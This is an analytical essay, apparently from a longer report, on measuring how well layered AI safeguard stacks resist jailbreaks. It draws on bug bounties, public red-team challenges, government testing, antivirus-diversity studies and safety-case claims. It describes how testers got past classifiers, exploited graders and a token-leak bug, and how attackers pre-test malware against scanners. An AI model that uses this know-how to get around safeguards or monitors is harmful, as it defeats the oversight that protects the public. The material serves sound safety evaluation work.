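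The seven-layer stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 26% for the guard model alone, and added little protection against the genetic search. The search breached the full stack in 7 of 300 attempts and the guard model alone in 9, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The extra layers might be more worthwhile against the attacker model, since the refusal-priming prompt was strong where the guard model was weak. A stack of just those two layers would be the obvious one to test, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack that pair.

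## What red-team exercises and bounties measure

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system with its owner's permission, and in a bounty the owner pays those who succeed. An automated benchmark sends a fixed set of prompts and counts how many get through. Even the searches that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran used fixed methods and budgets, and their targets were small models. Red-teamers usually face a complete safeguard stack around a commercial model, and when one approach fails they can think of another. The natural measure is how much time, how much money or how many attempts they need to succeed for the first time. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to measure roughly this instead of operating time.

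Testers who give up also provide some information, because someone who stops after 20 hours without success would have needed more than 20. If nobody succeeds, the exercise gives only lower limits like this, and no one can tell from it how much longer success would have taken.

### A bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a large bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Constitutional classifiers are guardrail classifiers trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the tested system, one classifier read the prompt and another checked the answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it. The testers had to get past both classifiers and the model's own refusals.

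Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. These testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on the testers' own reports.

Each tester received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize of $15,000 was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that obtained answers to all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader found that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

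No one found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none contained full-detail answers to more than five. The layers still had failures in common, because testers found some way past every layer for each of the ten questions. Even the question that was hardest to get answered had half-detail answers in four reports. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the testers had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

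On his weblog, Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal to model a non-expert attacker who needs reliable, detailed help with most steps of a complex process. The goal suits that threat, but if one answer were enough to cause serious harm, partial successes would be more relevant.

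The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for public use. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. In automated tests of this version, the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The bounty's null result, however, applies only to the prototype.

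Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025 to jailbreak a classifier-guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Four participants got the model to answer all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

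The participants had two advantages over most real attackers. A grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could discover only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers.

### Comparing successive stacks

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four stacks, again with paid testers who faced refusals and classifiers together. The paper counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions at half detail, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

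| Classifiers in the stack | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Refusals in normal use | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
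| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the design from the 2025 bounty. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in it and estimated that each took an average of 27 hours. The single universal jailbreak in the second row took 100 hours. The last row shows the system that Anthropic built for production. Testers found no universal jailbreak in it in an estimated 1,736 hours, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

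Compute use has clearly fallen a lot, but the gain in robustness is much less certain. If the production system were no better than the one in the first row, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The three later stacks together give better evidence of progress, since their combined rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is less than half that of the first.

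The stacks in these campaigns also guarded different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones for practice. It also raised the top prize and paid less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting partial successes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also attacks companies' AI systems to test their safeguards. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long.

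Each figure comes from one successful attack, so luck could account for part of the difference. If the chance of success per minute were constant during a test and the two systems were equally resistant, the second would take at least 42 times as long to break as the first in about 2% of comparisons, and at least ten times as long in about 9%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the same test would not reliably detect a smaller improvement.

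The institute presents this pair as an example of progress and stresses that other systems have improved much less. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work each company put into its defences.

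### Which layers the testers faced

The number of layers an attacker faces can depend on the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One likely reason is that some developers build extra classifiers for only one kind of misuse. Such classifiers are partial checkers in Popov and Strigini's sense. The five-hour figure would then measure the resistance of a full stack, while the 10-minute figure would measure the resistance of a stack with fewer layers.

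Sharma and colleagues estimated what each layer contributed by replaying a random tenth of the bounty's prompts with some layers removed. With no safeguards, about 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. The rate was probably this low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, the prompt classifier to 2%, and the answer classifier to 0.5%.

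Together, the classifiers therefore missed about 3.6% of the prompts that the refusing model answered (0.5 ÷ 14). This is the conditional miss rate in the joint-failure equation, measured on prompts from real attempts to beat the stack. But it is an average over all attempts, including clumsy ones, and a persistent tester learns to send better prompts. The replay also gives little evidence of how well refusals work in general, because the testers had written their prompts to avoid refusals.

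In Anthropic's production system, a probe checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The two stages therefore do not form a one-out-of-two system, because any harmful exchange the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by making the probe very sensitive. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, although the system refuses only 0.05%.

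There is evidence that a probe and a classifier complement each other when both judge an exchange. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. The second result is better evidence of useful diversity, since the choice of prompts can itself produce low correlation. But nobody had adapted these recorded exchanges to the combination.

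Developers' documents from 2026 mix results for different sets of layers. OpenAI protects its GPT-6 Astra model with trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure probably describes refusals without the classifiers, because it appears in an account of improvements to the model itself. The share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a considerable improvement, but this benchmark score does not measure how much effort an attacker would need.

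OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's risks and tests, also cites internal and external jailbreak testing. Based on this and offline tests, OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. The comparison doesn't show how many hours a skilled outsider would need to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI also says the programme combined testing with remediation, so it may have changed the safeguards after some of the attacks.

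Changing safeguards after a red-team exercise can leave the final version untested. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

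Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had temporarily given those safeguards a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms. The result therefore applies to the stricter setting, and Anthropic would need new tests to support the same claim after narrowing the margin.

The card also describes tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result concerns the model's refusals, while the finding about critical jailbreaks concerns its cyber safeguards, so a reader cannot combine the two into a failure rate for the whole stack. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators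 who tested the model before release, but testing a model's abilities or behaviour does not necessarily involve attacking its safeguards.

### What a null result shows

Suppose n testers attack the same stack, each has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and their results are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

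(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first bounty, the bound is about 1.6%. If each tester's chance of success had been higher than that, at least one would have found a universal jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

The 1.6% bound applies to each tester separately. If p were that high, a second group of 183 similar people would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, and four (1.2%) answered every question. Both rates are below the bound, so the later success would have been compatible with the earlier null result even if the two stacks and sets of questions had been identical.

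The count of zero also depends on what the organisers count as a failure of the stack. Sharma and colleagues excluded one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The answer classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a bug let the testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker would have benefited from the bug as much as from a missed detection. Counting the report as a successful jailbreak would raise the upper bound to about 2.6%.

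The bound also assumes that the testers fail independently, although many of them may have read the same papers and tried the same ideas. Suppose the 183 testers used only 20 different approaches, and each approach either worked for everyone who tried it or for no one. The exercise would then amount to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the chance that a new approach works would be about 14%. Eckhardt and Lee's problem also applies to testers, because those from different teams can fail together for the same reason that separately written programs do.

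Testers also differ in skill, and the bound describes the average member of the population they came from. If one attacker in 500 were certain to succeed, a random group of 183 would include no such person about 69% of the time, but a group of 10,000 would include about 20. Cunningham and colleagues report such a case. No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the stack with a small classifier followed by a larger one, despite 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

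Even for equally skilled attackers, the bound covers only the hours that the testers worked. The 183 testers averaged about 26 hours each, and the people who later found universal jailbreaks against the newer implementation of that design needed an average of 27. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of testing. A better-funded attacker might keep going for much longer. The public demonstration would have ended in a null result if Anthropic had closed it after five days.

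One can instead calculate the bound per hour. Zero successes in 4,720 hours give an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, and the 1,736 hours on the production system give a limit of about one per 580 hours. But this calculation assumes that 1,000 people working for one hour each are equivalent to one person working for 1,000 hours. If a successful attack takes weeks to develop, the 1,000 people may have no chance of finding it.

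Finally, p can change after the exercise. Later attackers can study published accounts of what earlier testers tried, and they may have better tools. The UK institute's 10-minute success shows how much prior knowledge can matter. The expert only had to find and apply a public vulnerability, whereas the system that took more than seven hours required a new jailbreak.

Anthropic's testers did have two advantages that most real attackers would lack. They knew how the system was built, and they learned which of their answers had passed. These advantages give good reason to think that an ordinary misuser would do worse, but they do not make 3/n a valid bound for a different population of attackers.

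### A success after long effort

The universal jailbreak from the public demonstration supports two opposite judgements. One is that the stack failed, because at least one method got past every layer on all eight questions, and an attacker who searches for such a method needs to find only one.

On the other view, the stack worked. Hundreds of people tried for five days before any of them got every question answered, and most never did. When it opened the demonstration, Anthropic said the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but that finding one would take far more effort. The result is consistent with that prediction, but almost any other late success would be too, because Anthropic didn't specify how much more effort.

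A developer who wants credit for making attacks harder should therefore say beforehand how much effort the stack should withstand, and from whom. Seven hours of expert work would probably stop a curious teenager, but it is only one working day for a paid specialist. To tell how many of the seven hours the classifiers added, the developer also needs a baseline, which it could get by timing comparable testers against the same model with the classifiers switched off.

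The first judgement is right about any claim that no universal jailbreak exists, since one success refutes that claim. The second can be right about a claim of how much effort a jailbreak takes, but only for attackers who have to discover the method themselves. How long jailbreaking stays that difficult depends on whether the provider notices and blocks the method before it spreads. Anthropic chose not to do this during the demonstration, so the week's results provide no evidence of how well it would have worked.

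## What records of real attacks show

Bounties and red-team exercises measure what invited testers achieve under an organiser's rules, while records of real attacks come from people who attacked for their own reasons and without those rules. But these attackers may never have faced the combination of defences that a researcher later studies, so even a large record of attacks may contain no attempt to beat it.

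Researchers at City University London and their colleagues have analysed records of dozens of antivirus engines scanning the same malicious files. From these records, they could count how often two engines missed the same file. Littlewood and Strigini's model of two intrusion detectors required joint miss rates of this kind, which nobody had measured.

### Antivirus engines on collected malware

In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested antivirus engines on 1,599 files collected over 178 days between February and August 2008. The files came from a network of honeypots, decoy computers that attract attacks so that researchers can study them. These honeypots captured self-spreading malware. The researchers sent every file to VirusTotal, a web service that runs files through many companies' engines, and analysed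 the results of daily scans over the next 30 days. They tested only the part of each product that recognises known malware by its signature, so the complete products may have missed less.

The 32 engines missed 11.6% of all scans, mostly because of six engines with miss rates from 23% to 98%. The best engine missed 0.027%, or a single file over about ten days. Of the 496 pairs, 91 (18%) missed nothing, and 163 did better than the best single engine. Pairing two weak engines achieved little, since 14 of the 15 pairs from the weakest six still missed more than 10% of scans.

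*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) removed those six engines from the same data because no administrator would choose them and including them could exaggerate the benefit of diversity. Of the 325 possible pairs of the remaining 26 engines, 80 (25%) missed nothing, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 possible triples (52%). A fuller analysis, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), found that pairs missed on average about a tenth as much as single engines.

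The tenfold gain is real for this traffic, because every engine scanned files that had actually attacked a computer. The collection contained no harmless files, so the number of added false alarms is unknown. Requiring two engines out of three to agree would limit false alarms, but only 119 of the 2,600 triples missed nothing under that rule.

A second engine helps much less against an attacker who can choose among the collected files and pick the day. Every engine missed at least one file on some day, and 75% of pairs had at least one miss in common. Adding a second engine therefore reduced the share of systems that some file could defeat by only a quarter, although it reduced the average miss rate by about 90%. The average miss rate corresponds to J_avg and the share of systems that could be defeated corresponds to J_any, with the reachable inputs limited to the collected files.

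### A few files that most engines missed

Cukier, Gashi and colleagues repeated the study in August 2012 with 922 new files from honeypots in France, Germany, Morocco and the United States, and reported the results in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013). They used 42 engines and again excluded those that missed more than 10% of scans.

| | 2008 files | 2012 files |
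|---|---|---|
| Engines kept for the comparison | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | under 12% |
| Triples that missed nothing | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines that missed the same file on the same day | 14 | 31 |
| Pairs that this one file defeated on that day | 28% | 78% |

The last row follows from the row above it. In 2012, the 31 engines that missed the hardest file formed 465 of the 595 pairs. An informed attacker who sent that file on that day would have got past both engines in 78% of pairs, even though the three best engines each missed only about one scan in 20,000 over the whole period.

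Bishop and colleagues also measured each 2008 file's difficulty as the proportion of scans that missed it. This is an empirical difficulty function, with commercial engines in place of the programs that teams might write. When they kept only the ten best engines, at least three-quarters of the files had a difficulty of zero, but the hardest file still had a difficulty above 0.5. Using better engines removed the easy failures and left most of the hard ones, as the Eckhardt-Lee model would predict if some demands are hard for almost every design.

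The same analysis shows why results for large stacks need care. A simple model predicts that P(N), the share of N-engine systems in which at least one file gets past every engine, equals p^N, where p is the chance that a single engine misses at least one file. Bishop and colleagues found that p^(N²), with p fitted to the data, matched the 2008 results much better, but they could not derive this formula. It implies that each extra engine helps far more than the simple model predicts. The small pool of engines may partly explain why it fits. No file got past more than 14 of the 26 engines on one day, so P(15) had to be zero. In the 2012 data, P(N) was not certain to be zero until N reached 32.

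The number of scans also overstates the amount of evidence. Scanning one file on 30 days does not provide 30 independent tests, and the files were often related. Of the 1,599 files in 2008, 1,054 had appeared only once and were probably copies of malware that alters itself whenever it spreads. Gashi and colleagues grouped these into 81 families.

### How detection changed over time

Signature engines usually cannot detect a file until a vendor has seen it. Bishop and colleagues call the period before an engine recognises a file the "at risk time". If a user runs two engines, that time ends when the faster vendor adds a signature, so the pair can protect the user sooner than one engine alone, even if both miss the file at first. Vendors differed considerably in how quickly they recognised the hardest files.

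Engines sometimes stopped detecting files they had previously caught. One engine did so for 586 files, and some switched back and forth on the same file. Five of the ten engines with the lowest miss rates lost some detections. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted signatures that caused false alarms. In 2012, Cukier and colleagues again found such losses, including in two of the ten best engines. A joint miss rate therefore describes two engines with the signatures they had on particular dates, much as a safeguard stack's miss rate describes one version of each layer.

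A miss rate averaged over daily scans can also hide the period most useful to an attacker. If a pair misses a file on the first day and catches it for the next 29, its miss rate is 3.3%, but everyone who received the file on the first day was unprotected. The study itself may have shortened that period, because VirusTotal shares poorly detected files with all vendors.

### Authors who test before release

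A malware author who wants to keep a new file secret can avoid VirusTotal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a service that operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and told hackers, for a fee, whether antivirus software would detect their malware. The Hacker News (2018) reported that, unlike legitimate scanning services, Scan4you promised not to share information about uploaded files with antivirus companies.

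Police closed a later service, AVCheck, in May 2025. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reports that it let criminals test malware on multiple antivirus engines before using it. Tech Monitor describes malware writers who disguise their programs, test them on such platforms and release them only when they remain undetected.

Private testing changes what a second engine achieves. Suppose one engine misses 1% of the variants a malware author can produce, and a pair misses 0.1%. These figures are invented, but their tenfold ratio matches the City data. If a user receives a variant at random, the pair is a tenth as likely to miss it. An author who tests first needs about 100 variants on average to get past the single engine and about 1,000 to get past both. The author then releases only a variant that worked, so the pair misses all of the malware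 at release. Against this author, the second engine only adds the work of testing about ten times as many variants, and software may do much of that work.

The City studies do not show how many of the collected files had gone through such a test. High detection rates don't rule out such testing, because self-spreading malware can keep circulating long after vendors have learned to recognise it. The smaller benefit in 2012 doesn't show that more malware authors were testing either, since the honeypots, the engines and the length of the study had all changed.

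Someone attacking a hosted chatbot usually has less privacy, because each test goes through the provider's service and leaves a record unless the attacker can obtain a copy of the model and its classifiers. If a guardrail classifier's weights are public, the attacker loses part of this disadvantage and can run the classifier as often as needed without the provider seeing.

### What a chatbot provider would need to record

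The City researchers could count joint misses because every engine scanned every file, even files that another engine had already flagged. A chatbot stack often stops processing a request once one safeguard blocks it. If a classifier rejects a prompt before the model reads it, the provider does not learn whether the model would have refused.

A developer's misuse report or transparency page can therefore describe many real attacks without showing how well the layers complement each other. A count of closed accounts has no denominator, and an account of a single successful jailbreak shows that a joint failure exists but not how common such failures are. To estimate the terms in the diversity equations, readers would need figures like these:

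| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every layer's verdict on each known harmful attempt, including layers after the first block | How often the layers miss the same attempts |
| Harmful answers that passed every layer, with the number of conversations reviewers checked and how they chose them | How many joint misses the ordinary logs leave out |
| Each attacker's attempts in order, including those across linked accounts | The effort before a first success |
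| The time from a method's first success to its first block | How long the stack remained at risk |
| The version of each layer at every attempt | Which stack the results describe |
| Harmless conversations that each layer blocked | The cost of the extra protection |

A provider could get the first figure by running the remaining layers in the background after a block, or by replaying stored prompts, as Anthropic did for part of its first bounty. Replaying is less accurate for attacks that span several messages, because an attacker might have written a different second message after a different first reply.

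### Joint misses that nobody sees

A more serious problem than incomplete verdicts is that the record is most likely to omit the failures that matter most, those in which every layer misses the attack. A provider learns about an attack mainly when a layer flags it or someone reports it later, so an attack that every layer misses may leave no sign that anything harmful happened, even if the provider has every layer's verdict.

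As an invented example, suppose attackers send 10,000 harmful requests to a two-layer stack, and the provider runs both layers on every request. Each layer misses 1,000 requests, and both miss the same 400. Later reviews find 5% of these joint misses, or 20 requests, so the other 380 never enter the record.

| | All harmful requests | Requests the provider knows about |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,620 |
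| Missed by the first layer | 1,000 (10%) | 620 (6.4%) |
| Missed by the second layer | 1,000 (10%) | 620 (6.4%) |
| Missed by both | 400 (4%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Joint rate if the layers were independent | 1% | 0.4% |
| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also missed | 40% | 3.2% |

The provider's record understates the joint miss rate by a factor of about 19. The layers actually fail together four times as often as independent layers would, but in the record they appear to fail together half as often as independent layers. An analyst relying on the record might conclude that each layer was particularly good at catching what the other missed.

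More traffic would not correct this error, because the additional joint misses would be just as hard to see. The provider needs a way to find harmful exchanges that does not depend on the layers. The City studies did this with honeypots, which collected files that had attacked a decoy, whether or not any engine recognised them.

For a chatbot, reviewers could check a random sample of the conversations that no layer flagged. If the 400 joint misses were among ten million such conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain about four. Reviewers would have to read the whole sample to get a very imprecise estimate, which also assumes that they recognise harm. Searching for suspicious conversations would find more cases per hour, but reviewers who look for the same signs as the classifiers would tend to miss the same attacks.

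### Attempts that attackers drop or share

Even a complete record of joint misses could give a poor forecast, because attackers learn from the same events. They drop prompts that fail and reuse or share prompts that work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers divide their attempts equally among 100 jailbreak methods and only one method works, so 1% of attempts succeed. If someone publishes that method and half of the next month's attempts use it, the success rate rises to about 50%, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

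The record can also make the stack look stronger than it is. After the provider blocks the published method, people may keep trying it for months. Thousands of failed attempts then lower the average success rate, and a new method that one careful attacker has used twice hardly changes it. Old malware that keeps reaching honeypots can similarly inflate the measured detection rates of antivirus engines.

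Providers can reduce this distortion by counting each method once and reporting its first few uses separately from later copies. This requires deciding which prompts belong to the same method, as Gashi and colleagues grouped files into families. The resulting rate would describe newly discovered attacks better than a count of all traffic, but it would cover only the attacks the provider had found.

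## Which reliability claims the evidence can support

A developer that relies on layered safeguards eventually has to explain in writing why they are good enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. AI developers have begun to adopt the format. A safety case for layered safeguards depends on how often the layers fail together, even if the developer doesn't mention it.

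### What developers write about their layers

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a general claim for layering: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one layer fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit it or alert the company.

Both passages claim that layers help, and neither claims that the layers fail independently. The weaker claim is easy to satisfy. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the reduction in the miss rate from adding layer B to layer A as:

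P(A misses) × (1 − P(B misses | A misses))

Adding layer B to layer A reduces the share of attacks missed whenever B stops anything that A lets through. If A misses 1% of attacks and B misses 90% of those, the stack still misses 0.9%. OpenAI's wording would be true of that stack, although B adds almost nothing.

*Managing frontier AI risk* also states that, at each stage of a model's development, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are sufficient. This is better than judging each layer separately, but it depends on a standard for "sufficient", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires only that a highly capable model's risks be "sufficiently minimized" before release. In August 2026, OpenAI was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

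Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two arguments about misuse. An inability case is the argument that the model cannot give dangerous help, and a control case is the argument that mitigations prevent people from obtaining it. A safeguard stack needs a control case, which should show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and hoped instead to bound the probability of catastrophe. Neither goal requires the layers to fail independently, but a developer who calculated such a bound by multiplying miss rates would be assuming that they do.

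Company policies also specify who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of plans from 2025, lists Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group among the reviewers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when mitigations fall short. A committee can weigh evidence that can't be expressed in an equation, but outsiders can check its judgement only if the company also states which attackers the committee considered.

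The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes mitigations as "complementary layers of protection". "Complementary" suggests that each layer covers gaps in the others, which is a stronger claim than saying there are several layers. The report also notes that the choice of mitigations depends partly on what attackers can do.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend alignment training, containment and monitoring for models in training, but they do not cover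 deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They therefore support no figure for how well a released chatbot resists jailbreaks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed cite practical security advice to stack defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated, but nobody had measured the correlation.

### Independence in a proposal from fault-tolerant computing

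deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, state the assumption openly. Byzantine fault tolerance is a method that keeps a group of computers in agreement even if some of them send false or contradictory messages. deVadoss and Artzt propose running several AI models in parallel and acting only on an output that enough of them support. To tolerate f faulty models, the system needs at least 3f + 1, so four models can tolerate one fault.

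The method's guarantee holds however badly a faulty model behaves, but only if no more than one of the four models is faulty at once. A single prompt that misleads two of them exceeds that limit. If each model fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 0.06% of inputs. If all four fail on the same inputs, the figure is 1%, and an attacker who knows those inputs can exceed the limit every time.

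deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is void if one design flaw affects more than f models. They recommend different architectures, training data and vendors, but they also describe building AI modules with guaranteed differences in how they fail as an open research question. The proposal therefore assumes what the developer of a safeguard stack most needs to establish.

Voting can also be a poor way to combine safeguards. In one example, four driving modules identify an object as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car continues. If any module could stop the car, the fifth module would have stopped it, but the car would also make more unnecessary stops. In a safeguard stack, each layer can usually block on its own.

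### The premises behind 99.99%

If two layers each stop 99% of the same set of attacks, together they could stop anywhere from 99% to 100% of them. A developer who concludes from these figures that the pair stops 99.99% is assuming that the second layer also stops 99% of the attacks that the first one missed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed write the joint miss rate in terms of ρ, the correlation between the layers' misses. For two layers that each miss 1%, their formula becomes:

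P(both miss) = 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ

| Correlation | Both layers miss | The stack stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 99.69% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate. Testers would struggle to detect a correlation that small, because in 10,000 attacks it raises the expected number of joint misses from one to two.

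The claim also requires that both percentages come from the same attacks. If the developer tested the model's refusals on plain requests and the classifier on published jailbreaks, the product of the two percentages applies to neither set of attacks. Each layer must also be able to block any exchange by itself. A classifier that receives only the exchanges a probe forwards to it does not meet this condition.

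A claim that safeguards block 99.99% of attacks can hold only if "attack" means a single attempt. Even if that figure is correct and attempts succeed independently, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The claim also requires attackers to keep sending the same mixture of attacks that the developer tested.

### Four claims that can be defended

The developer can replace the 99.99% claim with one that states its limits. The figures in these examples are invented.

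| Scope | Defensible claim | Change in the attacker that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated profile | On attacks in the proportions this service received last quarter, this version of the stack lets through at most one in 10,000. | Attackers send a different mixture, even if every method in it is old. |
| Stated attack classes | For attempts sampled as in our tests from each of five named classes, the stack lets through at most 1%, whatever the proportions of the classes. | Attackers select the variants that work best within a class, or invent a new class. |
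| A stated amount of effort | An attacker with the skills, tools and information of our testers has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. | Attackers have more skill, better tools or more time, or somebody publishes a method that works. |
| All inputs | Under the assumptions of this proof, no input that a user can submit defeats both layers. | Attackers gain access that the proof excludes, or cause harm in a way that its definition of failure leaves out. |

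To support the profile claim with 95% confidence, the developer must run about 30,000 attacks sampled from the stated profile against the assembled stack, and none can get past it. The sample must also include attacks that every layer missed in normal use, so it cannot come only from the layers' alerts.

To support the claim by class, the developer needs about 300 attempts in each class with no successes. The claim then holds whatever proportions the classes arrive in, for the reason given with Littlewood and Strigini's bound. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a result of this type. Adversarial distillation means training another model on a model's outputs without authorisation. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover a model's protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before an answer. In tests with adaptive automated attackers, the average success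 rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

That is a useful claim because it specifies the kind of attack, the type of attacker and the versions tested. But the best attack in the class can succeed more often than the average, and a human attacker might find methods that the automated ones missed. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 attempts. The model and the safeguards also changed together, so the improvement does not show how much any one layer contributed.

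Only testers who work for the full 40 hours can provide evidence for the effort claim. If 59 comparable testers each work that long independently and all fail, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that such a tester has at most a 5% chance of success. Anthropic's total of 1,736 hours of testing on its production system cannot support such a claim without information on how long each tester worked.

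The claim about all inputs needs a proof that the layers have no shared failures, like the one Cox and colleagues sought for their server variants. deVadoss and Artzt consider formal verification often impractical for complex learning systems, and say that for language models it tends to provide statistical assurances rather than definitive proof. Even a complete proof would depend on its definition of failure. An attacker might split a dangerous project into questions that are each harmless, and neither layer would fail by the proof's definition when it allowed them.

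### From red-team hours to real-world risk

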